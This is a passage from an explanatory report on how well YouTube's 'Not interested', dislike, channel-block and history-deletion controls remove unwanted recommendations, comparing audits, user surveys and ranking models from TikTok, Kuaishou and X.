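Each percentage is based on about 50 recommendations, ten from each of five accounts. The rise from 26% to 34% is therefore a change from 13 videos to 17, and the rise from 24% to 28% is from 12 to 14. Neither rise was significant. The topic share also rose in the control accounts for the same topics, from 32% to 42% on the political right and from 20% to 34% on the political left. If those accounts show what would have happened anyway, the dislikes slightly reduced the rise.

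The experiment provides a rough measure of how much these percentages vary by chance. The researchers drew five sets of videos for each topic and used the same five sets for every strategy, so before the accounts began rejecting anything, the seven groups within a topic had watched the same videos, in the same week, from the same part of Ohio. Their topic shares still ranged from 12% to 28% among the Alt-Right groups, and in each of the other topics the highest and lowest groups were 12 to 14 percentage points apart. A rise of eight points is well within that variation.

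The same noise affects the decreases, so a single cell is weak evidence that dislikes either work or backfire. The evidence for "Not interested" is more convincing because recommendations nearly disappeared for three of the four topics and fell by almost two thirds for the fourth.

### Blocked channels and the ones that replaced them

After the channel block, on-topic recommendations still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage, and nearly all of them came from channels the account hadn't blocked. Each block covers only one channel, so blocking should work best when few channels supply the topic. Before the attempts began, about three quarters of the Alt-Right recommendations came from channels the account had already watched. On the political left, where the list included local news and talk shows, unfamiliar channels supplied 13 recommendations for every one from a familiar channel. As expected,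 the largest relative fall after blocking was in the Alt-Right topic, at 64%. But four topics are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether YouTube was holding back unfamiliar Alt-Right channels or whether few such channels were left on the site.

After 40 "Not interested" clicks, no channel on which an account had clicked the button appeared in its recorded homepage recommendations, although YouTube's spokesperson had described the button as removing one video. Recommendations from other channels on the topic also fell, to between 0% and 10% of the total depending on the topic, which was lower in every case than after the channel block.

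"Not interested", the less specific button, removed both the channels and much of the topic. One possible reason is that YouTube treats a block as a complaint about the channel and "Not interested" as a complaint about the content. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the researchers could see only the system's recommendations.

The results also don't settle whether blocking a channel reduces similar videos from other channels, as Mozilla found. That would require knowing how many recommendations those other channels would have supplied without the block. The control accounts can't provide this number because they blocked nothing, so they had no "other" channels to compare.

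### Beside the video

None of the strategies had a significant effect on watch-page recommendations. The average relative change of −9% for "Not interested" is an artefact of averaging percentages across topics. Among Alt-Right accounts, the number of on-topic suggestions fell from two to one, which counts as a 50% reduction, but the total for all four topics rose from 60 to 62 out of 200.

The buttons often had little to undo, because watching videos on a topic had barely changed these suggestions. The researchers always recorded them beside the same video, which came from the account's own topic. When that topic was the political left, 41% of the suggestions were on topic at the start and 42% were after the account watched 40 videos. The video being played seems to have determined most of the suggestions beside it.

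The political right is a better test because viewing did raise the topic's share, from 12% to 28%. "Not interested" didn't reverse this increase; the share went from 32% to 30% in accounts that used it. In accounts that deleted their history, the share fell from 32% to 16%, which looks like a real effect but wasn't statistically significant with only five accounts.

Tomlein and colleagues, by contrast, had reduced conspiracy videos on the watch page, but they took their first measurement beside a video promoting the conspiracy theory and their second beside one debunking it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the change of video explains much of the difference. If so, probably no button will keep jazz out of Ruth's suggestions while she is watching a jazz clip. The experiment doesn't show what she would see beside a tennis match, where old jazz recommendations might be easier to remove.

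### Why one experiment found 11% and the other 88%

The two studies give very different impressions of "Not interested", and they disagree about which control is best.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented in Mozilla's trial | Fall in topic share with simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% (watched videos), 30% (recommended videos) |
| History deletion | 29% | 77% |
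| Channel block | 43% | 49% |

Only the channel block has similar figures in both studies. Many features of Mozilla's trial could have made the buttons look weak, but most of them would have made the block look weak too. A good explanation has to account for why "Not interested" in particular worked so much better when a script used it.

The number of clicks is the best candidate explanation for the difference. The scripts rejected the same topic at every opportunity, while Mozilla's participants clicked only occasionally. A single click doesn't show why a user rejected a video, but after a dozen clicks on videos about the same subject, the subject is the obvious reason. If each click removed 11% of the remaining similar recommendations, 18 clicks would remove 88% of the original total, so the same button could produce both figures.

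The effects of blocks wouldn't build up in this way if each one mainly removed one channel and let others take its place. This would explain why forty attempts with the block achieved little more than the occasional block did in Mozilla's trial, but it is still conjecture. Liu and colleagues recorded nothing between the first attempt and the last, so their data can't show whether the topic vanished after five clicks or faded gradually. Testing accounts that stopped after one, five or twenty clicks would show which happened.

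What people watch after clicking probably matters too. The "Not interested" accounts watched nothing between attempts, unlike Mozilla's volunteers. No one has tested this on YouTube by varying what accounts watch while keeping their clicks the same. The closest test is on TikTok, where Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026) had some accounts reject a topic and then start watching it again. In five of 15 runs, these accounts got significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that kept rejecting it. Watching a topic again can therefore sometimes override earlier rejections on TikTok.

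Simulated accounts and real users also differ in the length of their viewing history, and the effect of this difference is untested. The scripts had one chance to reject the topic for each video they had watched about it. A person who has watched jazz every evening for a year would need hundreds of clicks to match that ratio. It is unknown whether YouTube weighs clicks against views in anything like this way, but 40 clicks would probably have less effect after 1,000 views than after 40.

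The measures differ as well, and it isn't obvious which is stricter. Liu and colleagues' coders had to distinguish the Alt-Right from a milder movement, often called the Alt-Lite, which shares many of its targets but claims to reject white supremacism. An account whose recommendations changed from Alt-Right to Alt-Lite videos would therefore count as a success, although Mozilla's assistants might well have called the new videos too similar to the old ones. Conversely, a local news report and a celebrity interview from two left-leaning channels belong to the same topic, but Mozilla's assistants might not have called them similar. Nobody has applied both measures to the same recommendations.

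There is some evidence on whether timing explains the gap between the two studies. The simulated accounts finished in under six hours on average, so the effect was measured almost immediately. In Mozilla's trial, the controls worked about as well in later weeks as in the first, so a slow decline over a month doesn't explain the gap. A faster decline still could, with the effect strong for a few hours and mostly gone by the next day, because Mozilla's shortest period was a week.

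Both studies found stronger effects on the homepage. Mozilla's overall figures combine the homepage with the watch page, which would lower them, but this can't account for most of the gap. Mozilla found the controls only "slightly more effective" on the homepage. Even if "Not interested" prevented 88% of bad recommendations on the homepage and none on the watch page, the overall figure would be 11% only if seven in every eight bad recommendations came from the watch page.

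Mozilla's volunteers whose extension had no "Stop Recommending" button still used YouTube's own controls 37 times per 1,000 videos watched, or 23 times when Mozilla left out the heaviest users. If the control group did the same, every button in the trial, including the block, would have looked weaker. This may explain part of the general difference but not the change in order.

Together, the experiments suggest that Ruth has a reasonable chance of clearing jazz from her homepage if she clicks "Not interested" every time it appears and doesn't watch any. A single click probably won't do much. I expect a result between 11% and 88% for most people who make a serious effort, but I can't narrow that range from these experiments.

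### Audits since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on YouTube. Later audits have mostly varied what simulated accounts watch or read, rather than their use of the feedback buttons. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), for example, imitated people watching a series of recommended videos about abortion. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (2026) describes accounts that read 20 news articles outside YouTube and then return to its homepage. If reading elsewhere affects the homepage, a topic could come back even after a viewer has rejected it on YouTube and stopped watching videos about it.

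*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) used watch time to simulate interest in a topic and scored how relevant the following recommendations were. Interest in China raised the total relevance score by 7.73, while interest in the South China Sea raised it by 0.69, so YouTube apparently picked up the broad subject much more readily than the narrow one. The audit didn't test rejections, but if they work the same way, Ruth might find it easier to remove all jazz from her recommendations than to remove only piano trios.

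Liu and colleagues' 2022 results are now more than four years old, which is a serious limitation. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small changes in the simulation, such as slightly different topics, could also change the findings. The exact percentages from 2022 may therefore not hold for YouTube today, or for jazz, since the study covered four political and religious topics.

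The TikTok study also found, from data TikTok had stored about the simulated accounts, that the recommender may ignore some of their explicit actions. YouTube can't have ignored every "Not interested" click in the YouTube experiment, because the topic nearly disappeared. It could have ignored some of the dislikes, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of a real person's dislike.

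Viewers who click "Not interested" on a Short can now give a specific reason, according to Net Influencer. The 88% figure came from scripts in 2022 that clicked the button and refreshed the homepage straight away, without giving a reason. Nobody has published a test of whether giving a reason makes the button work better or only makes it remove less.

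## What users know, do and believe about the controls

The simulated accounts nearly cleared a topic from the homepage because they were programmed to find "Not interested" and keep clicking it. Many real viewers don't know the button exists, and those who do can't easily tell whether it works.

### Which controls people know

Liu and colleagues both simulated and surveyed YouTube users. For the survey, they recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 274 who passed three attention checks. Respondents saw a screenshot of each control, so they didn't need to know its name. The sample was younger than the overall population of American adults who use YouTube, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match that population's age and gender.

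| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| History deletion | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Channel block | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The figures for use cover only people who knew about the control and had received recommendations they didn't want. The ratings come only from people in that group who had used the control, 122 for "Not interested" and 48 for history deletion. The margins of error are four to eight percentage points for awareness, eight to 14 for use, and about 0.3 points for the ratings.

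Viewers rated the best-known control worst and the least-known control best. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but most people hadn't used it to change their recommendations. Multiplying awareness by use suggests that, among viewers with unwanted recommendations, roughly 46% have tried "Not interested", 35% have tried dislikes, and 28% each have tried the channel block and history deletion.

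At least 226 of the 274 respondents had received unwanted recommendations, so people didn't overlook the buttons for lack of a reason to use them. Age probably explains more of the lack of awareness. At least 44% of respondents knew about the channel block, but reweighting the answers by age and gender cut this to 35%, so the groups that the sample underrepresented, mainly people over 65, must have been less aware of it. Reweighting can't correct for the time that people on Prolific spend online, so awareness among ordinary viewers may be even lower.

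### Menus, loops and vague confirmations

The design organisation Simply Secure, now called Superbloom, examined YouTube's controls on Mozilla's behalf. It opened a new YouTube account in 2020 and mapped every path a viewer could take to change their recommendations.

Its main criticism was that the controls only work after YouTube has shown the user an unwanted video. For Ruth, an unwanted jazz concert is just a nuisance, but Liu and colleagues point out that a disturbing video may already have done harm by the time a viewer can object to it. The custom feed that YouTube launched in 2026 is only a partial exception.

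Superbloom also found a settings page that offered viewers a choice of what they see on YouTube but had no controls for making it. The history pages were worse, because two different pages were called "YouTube History", links labelled "My Activity" led to different places, and viewers could end up back where they started without changing anything.

It was less critical of the menu beside each homepage video, predicting that viewers would find it easily. The survey suggests otherwise, since 44% of people didn't know about one button in that menu and 65% didn't know about another. Designers who are looking for a control will find it sooner than people who don't know it exists.

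When viewers chose "Not interested" and gave a reason, YouTube replied that it would "tune" their recommendations, without explaining what that meant. The message after a channel block was much clearer. Superbloom concludes from such differences that YouTube made the controls confusing on purpose. That is possible, but its maps only show what was on the screen, and menus can also become confusing when a company adds to them for years.

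YouTube's March 2026 FAQ may not reach users who have never noticed the buttons. According to PPC Land, it appeared in the Help Center's community forum, where those users are unlikely to look.

### What an easier button changes

Mozilla tested whether people would give more feedback if it took less effort. YouTube's controls need at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the "Stop Recommending" button in Mozilla's extension needed one. Participants who had the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback.

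When Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. This result is probably sound even though the button itself could push someone over the limit, because that would remove more people from the group with the button and make its effect look smaller. Participants with the button also watched no less than the others, which answers the commercial objection that it would reduce viewing.

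Still, about two thirds of the people who had the new button never used it to reject a video, although they had installed an extension for reporting bad recommendations. A more convenient button mainly helps people who already have a complaint about what they are shown. In *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024), a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the main reason people gave for not using such controls was that they were happy with what they saw (68%). Only 10% said they couldn't find them.

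Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,403 British children aged 13 to 17 used a mock video app. They could scroll through eight harmless videos, with a thumbs-down always in view and "Not interested" behind a three-dot menu. 29% disliked at least one video, and 5% clicked "Not interested". The two buttons mean different things, so placing "Not interested" behind a menu may not explain the whole gap. Even so, YouTube may receive much less explicit negative feedback on Shorts now that it has removed the dislike button there.

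### What Mozilla's volunteers noticed

Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports a survey, conducted from December 2021 to April 2022, of 2,757 people who had downloaded its extension. Mozilla invited people to take the survey when they installed the extension, so they were mostly describing their experiences with YouTube's own buttons before the trial.

Of those who had used the controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% described a mixed result, so about half noticed at least some change. But Mozilla writes in its summary of the main findings that people feel the controls do "not change their recommendations at all", which was the view of the largest group but not of most people.

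Among the mixed answers, the most common complaint (23.7%) was that unwanted videos disappeared and then came back. Another 12.3% mentioned similar videos from channels they hadn't blocked, and 9.3% mentioned how much time and effort the controls took. Five of the quotations Mozilla prints carry the same respondent number, so those five may come from one very dissatisfied person.

Like the trial, the survey relied on volunteers who probably had strong feelings about YouTube. Mozilla collected no demographic data, so it couldn't reweight the answers as Liu and colleagues did. But the volunteers' pessimism isn't unusual. In Ofcom's survey, which covered content controls on social media and video platforms generally, 44% of those who had used the controls said their experience didn't change, 38% said it improved and 2% said it got worse.

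### Ways around the buttons

Many of the volunteers had worked out their own methods. The most common, with 224 mentions in Mozilla's survey, was to avoid or ignore certain videos, followed by using the search bar to steer recommendations (184). Others created a new account just to watch certain videos (73), used private browsing (43), deleted cookies (31) or connected through a VPN (15), which hides the user's location. One interviewee would log out to watch a Super Bowl commercial and then log back in.

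Some of these methods have a reasonable basis. Ignoring a video could count against it, as it did in YouTube's 2016 ranking network. Logging out should keep a view off the account's history, so Ruth could log out before watching a jazz clip from a friend to avoid sending a misleading signal.

Some people avoid videos they would enjoy because they worry about what YouTube will recommend next. Some of Mozilla's respondents skipped subjects they liked because they expected YouTube to recommend too many videos about them. *OtherTube* (2022), a study of a tool for browsing strangers' YouTube recommendations, found that participants hesitated to open a video in case it affected their own feed. YouTube can't easily distinguish this caution from lack of interest. If Ruth ignores a tennis documentary because she is afraid of getting ten more, YouTube may treat this as a sign that she doesn't like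 tennis documentaries.

Deliberate skipping is common on other platforms too. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Twenty-one had used "Not interested", and 20 had ignored or swiped past posts specifically to influence the algorithm. One preferred swiping because she thought a post that many people marked "Not interested" might not reach those who needed it.

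The Instagram users Hong (2025) interviewed for *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"* generally assumed that the button changed only their own feed, and they liked it for that reason. That assumption may not hold on YouTube, because Google's models have learned from everyone's rejections, though one click would hardly change what other people see.

### Beliefs compared with measurements

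Users rated the channel block highest, followed by history deletion, "Not interested" and dislikes. Mozilla's randomised trial produced almost the same order, with the last two practically tied. However, "Not interested" worked best for the simulated accounts.

Survey respondents who clicked "Not interested" now and then were in much the same position as Mozilla's participants, and they may have judged the button correctly for the way they used it. Liu and colleagues treat users' opinions as contradicting the evidence, but their scripts had up to 40 chances to press the button in a few hours, and hardly anyone uses it that way. Hong looked for people who pressed it unusually often and set the threshold at more than 12 times in a year.

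Mozilla's respondents were also right about the channel block. It mostly removed the blocked channel but not similar videos from other channels, as it did for the simulated accounts.

The rating of 4.1 may still overstate how well blocking works, because many people who block a channel wouldn't have seen it again soon anyway. Users also rated "Not interested" almost a full point above dislikes, although the trial found no clear difference between their effects. A likely reason is that a dislike leaves the page unchanged, whereas "Not interested" immediately removes the video, which feels like a result even though it shows only that YouTube registered the click.

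The trial's results give less support to the complaint that videos gradually come back, since the controls' average effect didn't fade noticeably over the weeks. Some of Mozilla's respondents blamed themselves for clicking on clickbait, and those clicks could bring a topic back in individual cases. People are also more likely to remember a rejected topic returning than the weeks when it was absent.

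Mozilla doesn't say which controls the 39.3% who noticed no effect had used. If they mostly pressed "Dislike" or "Not interested" once or twice, they were nearly right, because a reduction of 11% or 12% is too small to notice.

### Why a working control can seem dead

Viewers can't see the unwanted videos that a button stops, only those that get through. In Mozilla's control group, about 2.3% of recommendations resembled a given rejected video. If these were spread evenly, a viewer would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one in the next 100 recommendations. A control that cut the rate by 43% would reduce that chance only to 73%. Even after an 88% cut, the viewer would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one in the next 1,000, and participants in the trial saw about 25,000 each. A viewer who takes one such video as proof that a button failed would therefore conclude that almost any button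 fails.

Large improvements can also disappoint people. One of Mozilla's respondents kept rejecting music theory videos until they fell from half of the homepage to about a sixth, but said only that the recommendations "did sort of change". Kaplan and colleagues likewise point out that a control on TikTok can have a statistically significant effect and still not do what its users expect.

Delay makes it harder for users to connect a click with its result. An interviewee in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) said of such controls that "you have to give them a lot of time". In that time a user will have watched other videos, any of which could explain a change in recommendations. Users may also not know which of their actions affect recommendations. Most of the 21 young Koreans interviewed for *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm* (2026) were far from sure how Instagram worked, but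 they widely believed that memes from friends in private messages altered their recommendations. The study didn't check this belief against Instagram's data.

Users who know more about recommenders don't necessarily feel more in control. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 14 of 19 participants understood that likes, dislikes, blocks or searches could affect what they saw, yet 12 felt they had little control. Hong's interviewees were experienced users of "Not interested" but often couldn't tell how Instagram had used their clicks. Some thought their positive feedback had cancelled out those clicks, and others thought the platform couldn't or wouldn't hide the content.

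These doubts can become self-fulfilling. One participant in Li and colleagues' interviews noticed that "Not interested" stopped closely related posts but not loosely related ones, and began using it less. She also suspected that the platform reduced a topic a little at a time, and only went further after more feedback. The results from the simulated accounts are consistent with YouTube's button working that way. If it does, viewers who give up after two or three clicks will never see much effect.

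## Evidence from TikTok, Kuaishou and X

TikTok, the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou and the social network X also let people reject recommendations. Researchers have compared skipping with "Not interested" on TikTok, Kuaishou has tested a ranking model that accounts for skips, and X has published the weights it gives to predicted complaints. YouTube may work differently, but these cases show how a large platform can use rejections.

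### Clicking and skipping on TikTok

To compare the two signals fairly, Kaplan and colleagues needed accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the data TikTok's Android app sent to the company while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok treated these clones as if they had watched the videos themselves. In a test, TikTok showed four clones about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than it showed accounts with no history.

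The researchers then gave six clones of a cooking enthusiast three different instructions, two clones to each. Every clone saw 200 videos.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then clicked "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The clones that clicked got 84% fewer cooking videos than those that kept watching, and 70% fewer than those that skipped. The clones that clicked got about as few as accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Liu and colleagues found a similar reduction of 88% on YouTube's homepage, although they compared the same accounts before and after.

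In the paper's design, these clones watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so TikTok received a strong sign of interest along with every rejection, and the rejections had more effect. YouTube usually receives the same two signals when a viewer dislikes a video. TikTok's result shows that a recommender can give a rejection more weight than the viewing, but not that YouTube does.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs each. "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, and about as much in the other five. Its effect also lasted better when accounts started watching the topic again. In 11 runs, accounts that had only skipped then got significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that kept skipping, compared with five runs for "Not interested". After skipping, cooking came back in all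 five runs, but sports betting in only two.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts if people do nothing to undo it. The accounts either kept rejecting the topic or went back to watching it, and none simply stopped clicking. The follow-up covered only another 200 videos, which a keen user might watch in a day or two. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes studies of viewing histories donated by real users, but those studies looked at how TikTok personalises feeds and how people's behaviour changes over time. Nobody seems to have published a test of the button that follows real users for weeks.

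The results are most relevant to Shorts, which also plays one video at a time. They are less relevant to YouTube's homepage, where Ruth sees many videos at once and can ignore most of them without doing anything. Real TikTok users have to open the Share menu or long-press to reach "Not interested", so they probably click it much less often than the clones did.

### Why people skip videos they nearly like

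Skipping may have worked less well on TikTok because a skip is weaker evidence of dislike. In *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied skips on Kuaishou and WeChat's video service. They counted a video as skipped if the viewer left within three seconds, and as a positive example if the viewer watched more than half. Skips made up 29% of the Kuaishou data and 35% of the WeChat data. Explicit complaints were so rare that the researchers thought using them could hardly improve a model.

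The researchers compared skipped videos with videos the same person had watched at around the same time, using categories at three levels of detail. The skipped videos were often in the same categories as the watched ones, and more often than randomly chosen videos were, especially at the most detailed level.

Kuaishou had already chosen the videos to suit each user, so almost everything they could skip was close to their interests. If Ruth's feed is full of tennis, most of the videos she skips will be about tennis. A recommender that treated each skip as a complaint about the subject would remove the tennis videos she came for.

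Pan and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with skipped videos among its negative examples. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC fell from 0.583 to 0.551 on Kuaishou and from 0.645 to 0.568 on WeChat, likely because skipped and watched videos had similar vectors, so lowering the scores of skipped videos also lowered those of watched ones.

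Their own model instead tries to work out which aspect of a video the person objected to. It represents a user's taste as several "sub-interests", which might correspond to the style, the creator or the music. To explain why someone watched one video and recently skipped another, it looks for the sub-interest on which the two differ most:

chosen sub-interest = the k with the largest value of (e₊ · zₖ − e₋ · zₖ)

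Here e₊ is the vector of the watched video, e₋ the vector of the skipped one, and zₖ the vector of sub-interest k. Suppose Ruth watches a fast piano trio and skips a slow one. Both might score 0.8 for jazz, while the first scores 0.7 for energy and the second 0.1. The difference is zero for jazz and 0.6 for energy, so the model treats energy as the sub-interest that mattered. The model learns its sub-interests from data, and they may not match labels like "jazz" or "energy".

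This raised AUC to 0.636 on Kuaishou and 0.661 on WeChat. Removing everything the model learned from skips lowered AUC to 0.572 and 0.608, so the same kind of data helped this model but harmed another. These tests used recorded behaviour and did not change anyone's recommendations. Google's live test, in which training on skips improved several measures, shows that a simpler method can also work.

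### Kuaishou's live test

Kuaishou has deployed a model of this general kind. In *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, Pan, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe a ranking model that uses skips as both an input feature and a training label. The input marks each video in a person's history that they left within three seconds, and the model is trained to predict whether they will skip the next video.

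The model also makes two predictions about whether the person will watch for longer than most people do. It combines all three predictions in a weighted sum, and according to the paper, the weight on a predicted skip should be negative. The YouTube ranking model that Zhao and colleagues described in 2019 uses the same basic method, including the shared "experts" that make the predictions. Like Google, Kuaishou doesn't publish its weights.

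In a seven-day test on 5% of users, viewing time rose by 0.16%, and people used Kuaishou's "reduce similar videos" button 0.25% less often. Use of the button fell by 2.18% on the page that shows videos in two columns, but by only 0.09% on the page that plays one video after another. The two-column page is more like YouTube's homepage, because people choose what to open on both, and the other page is more like Shorts. Google also found that training on dislikes had a larger effect on its homepage than in its continuous feed.

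It is hard to say how much of this came from skips, because the version Kuaishou used for comparison lacked the whole component that reads a person's history, including the marks for videos they had watched at length. The test therefore measured the combined benefit of knowing about good and bad reactions. The paper also gives no margins of error, which matters for changes as small as 0.09%.

Pan and colleagues then followed more than 600,000 users for six months and found that those who gave more negative feedback got more varied recommendations. They attribute this to the model adjusting to the feedback. But people who get more varied recommendations will also come across more videos they don't like, and skip them. They don't separate the two explanations.

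YouTube could copy most of this for Shorts, but a three-second rule wouldn't suit its longer videos. It would miss someone who closes a two-hour concert after a minute, even though that person has rejected it as clearly as someone who flicks past a clip. YouTube also tries to predict both viewing and satisfaction, and a model that reduces skips might keep people watching without making them more satisfied.

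### When a rejection means "enough for now"

Ruth might skip a sixth tennis clip because she has just watched five. The 2023 paper *Dual-interest Factorization-heads Attention for Sequential Recommendation* gives a similar example of a basketball fan who watches the first few basketball videos in a feed but skips a later one after seeing many, even though it still suits the fan's taste.

A model can't learn this from a list of watched videos alone. Recommenders often use attention, which calculates how much each past video should count towards the next prediction. Ordinary attention gives the most weight to past videos that resemble the one being considered. For the basketball fan, that resemblance should count in favour of another basketball video after two games but against it after 20. The paper's model keeps watched and skipped videos in one sequence but uses separate parts of its attention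 for different combinations, such as a watched video and a skipped one. It can then learn that a long run of similar videos often ends in a skip.

On 12 days of data from a short-video app, where 46% of the reactions were skips, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.834 for the best alternative. On Amazon toy reviews, where only 17% of the ratings were negative, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.728 to 0.733. The gains fit the idea that the order of good and bad reactions is useful information. The paper doesn't measure how often people skip because they have had enough, and the basketball fan is only an illustration.

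YouTube could learn about repetition in the same way, and the "already watched" option lets viewers report directly what these models have to estimate. For other clicks, YouTube would need to consider timing. A viewer who clicks "Not interested" after five tennis clips in a row might just want a break from tennis, while the same click on the first video of the evening is more likely to be a real complaint.

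### Separate histories for likes and dislikes

Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, take nearly the opposite approach and split a person's history in two. One network learns to predict the next item the person will like from earlier items they liked. Another does the same for items they dislike. The training loss is:

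loss = L₊ + αL₋ + βL꜀

L₊ and L₋ are the prediction errors of the two networks. L꜀ is a contrastive term, which pulls the prediction towards the next liked item and away from the ones the person disliked. The researchers tune α and β to weight the last two terms.

They tested the model on two sets of film ratings from MovieLens, toy reviews from Amazon, and viewing records from Kion, a film and television service. None of these is a short-video feed. They also defined "disliked" loosely. Any toy review below five stars counts as negative, even one with four, and the Kion label is based on how little of a film the person watched.

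Most studies only check how often a model's top ten recommendations include the next item a person liked. Ivanova and colleagues also checked how often they include the next item a person disliked. The table gives both percentages for each model. The second is calculated from the published differences.

| Dataset | Whole history in one list | Liked items only | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 16.8% liked, 18.4% disliked | 15.9%, 8.6% | 17.2%, 9.9% |
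| MovieLens-20M | 9.0%, 8.6% | 8.7%, 6.0% | 9.3%, 6.5% |
| Amazon toys | 12.8%, 17.0% | 10.0%, 6.4% | 11.1%, 6.9% |
| Kion | 21.8%, 14.6% | 21.4%, 11.1% | 21.6%, 11.2% |

The model that treated every past item alike did badly. On two of the four datasets, it was better at finding items people would dislike than items they would like. Deleting the disliked items from the history solved most of this problem. Compared with that fix, the two networks found slightly more liked items on every dataset, but also slightly more disliked ones. The paper's claim that the networks reduce unwanted recommendations is therefore true compared with the first model, but not compared with deleting the disliked items.

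This model learns from dislikes during training, but it uses only the network for liked items when it makes recommendations. If Ruth dislikes a concert, that can affect her recommendations only after the engineers retrain the model, and then only through small changes to the vectors that all users share.

### X's published weights

X shows mostly short written posts, so it is the least like YouTube of the three. It is also the only one whose scoring weights are public, although the code it released for its "For You" feed in January 2026 did not include them, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. That code predicts 15 possible reactions to each post. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

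X added the weights in August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. They can't check that the live site uses exactly the same code and settings. Social Media Today listed the weights as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block, compared with 0.5 for a like.

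*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that X multiplies each reaction's weight by the probability that a particular viewer will react that way, not by the number of people who already have. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Complaints need large weights because they are rare.

By early December the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, and a like was worth 0.708, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by someone who follows each release of the code. Suppose X predicts a 10% chance that Ruth will like a post and a 0.1% chance that she will mark it "not interested":

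- like: 0.10 × 0.708 = +0.071
- "not interested": 0.001 × −55.72 = −0.056

On X, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of a complaint cancels most of what a predicted one-in-ten chance of a like adds to a post's score. If the negative predictions outweigh all the positive ones, X ranks the post below every post with a positive score. YouTube could treat dislikes the same way.

X has raised the weight for "not interested" four times since August, by 29% in total, which Mick describes as a larger penalty for posts likely to get that response. The weight of a like rose even faster, so one predicted "not interested" offset about 86 predicted likes in August and 79 in December.

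The weights still don't show how much Ruth's own clicks change X's predictions for her. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one on TikTok.

A large negative weight also doesn't guarantee a feed that people approve of. Twitter (now X) already gave predicted negative feedback a high weight in the code it published in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Yet a study described in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) found that X learns what people hate and shows them more of it. One possible reason is that angry people often reply, and in the August code a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like. A post that someone hates can therefore score well if they are likely to reply and unlikely to press one of the negative feedback buttons. On YouTube, watch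 time could have a similar effect, since people sometimes watch a video to the end because it annoys them.

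## Whether disliking a video can bring more of the same

On X, a post that people hate can spread because they reply to it. Many viewers and creators believe that disliking a YouTube video similarly brings more like it, because a dislike is engagement and YouTube promotes whatever engages people. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls* states the premise that "YouTube counts all engagement equally". It argues that the type of engagement doesn't matter because YouTube makes its money from engagement. But Superbloom studied YouTube's menus and didn't measure any recommendations.

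Disliking a video makes a viewer less likely to get similar ones, according to Rene Ritchie, whose job at YouTube is to explain the company to creators. Asked about dislikes in early 2026 on vidIQ's *Shadow Banning, Inauthentic Content and Dislikes with YouTube's Rene Ritchie*, he rejected the idea that any engagement is good engagement and said that "negative signals are negative". He said that liking a video makes similar recommendations more likely for that viewer. Todd Beaupré, who runs discovery at YouTube, has also listed dislikes, along with likes and survey answers, as signs of how viewers feel about the time they spend, according to Search Engine Journal. These are clear statements of company policy, but they aren't measurements of how dislikes affect recommendations.

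### Compared with what?

Suppose YouTube recommends the trio concert to Ruth. She can ignore it, watch it, or watch it and then dislike it. Call the number of similar recommendations she would get afterwards I, W and D respectively. Then:

- effect of the dislike, given that she watched = D − W
- effect of watching and disliking, compared with ignoring = D − I = (D − W) + (W − I)

The first can be negative while the second is positive. In that case YouTube and Ruth would both be right, because dislikes would reduce similar videos but Ruth would still get more jazz than if she had scrolled past.

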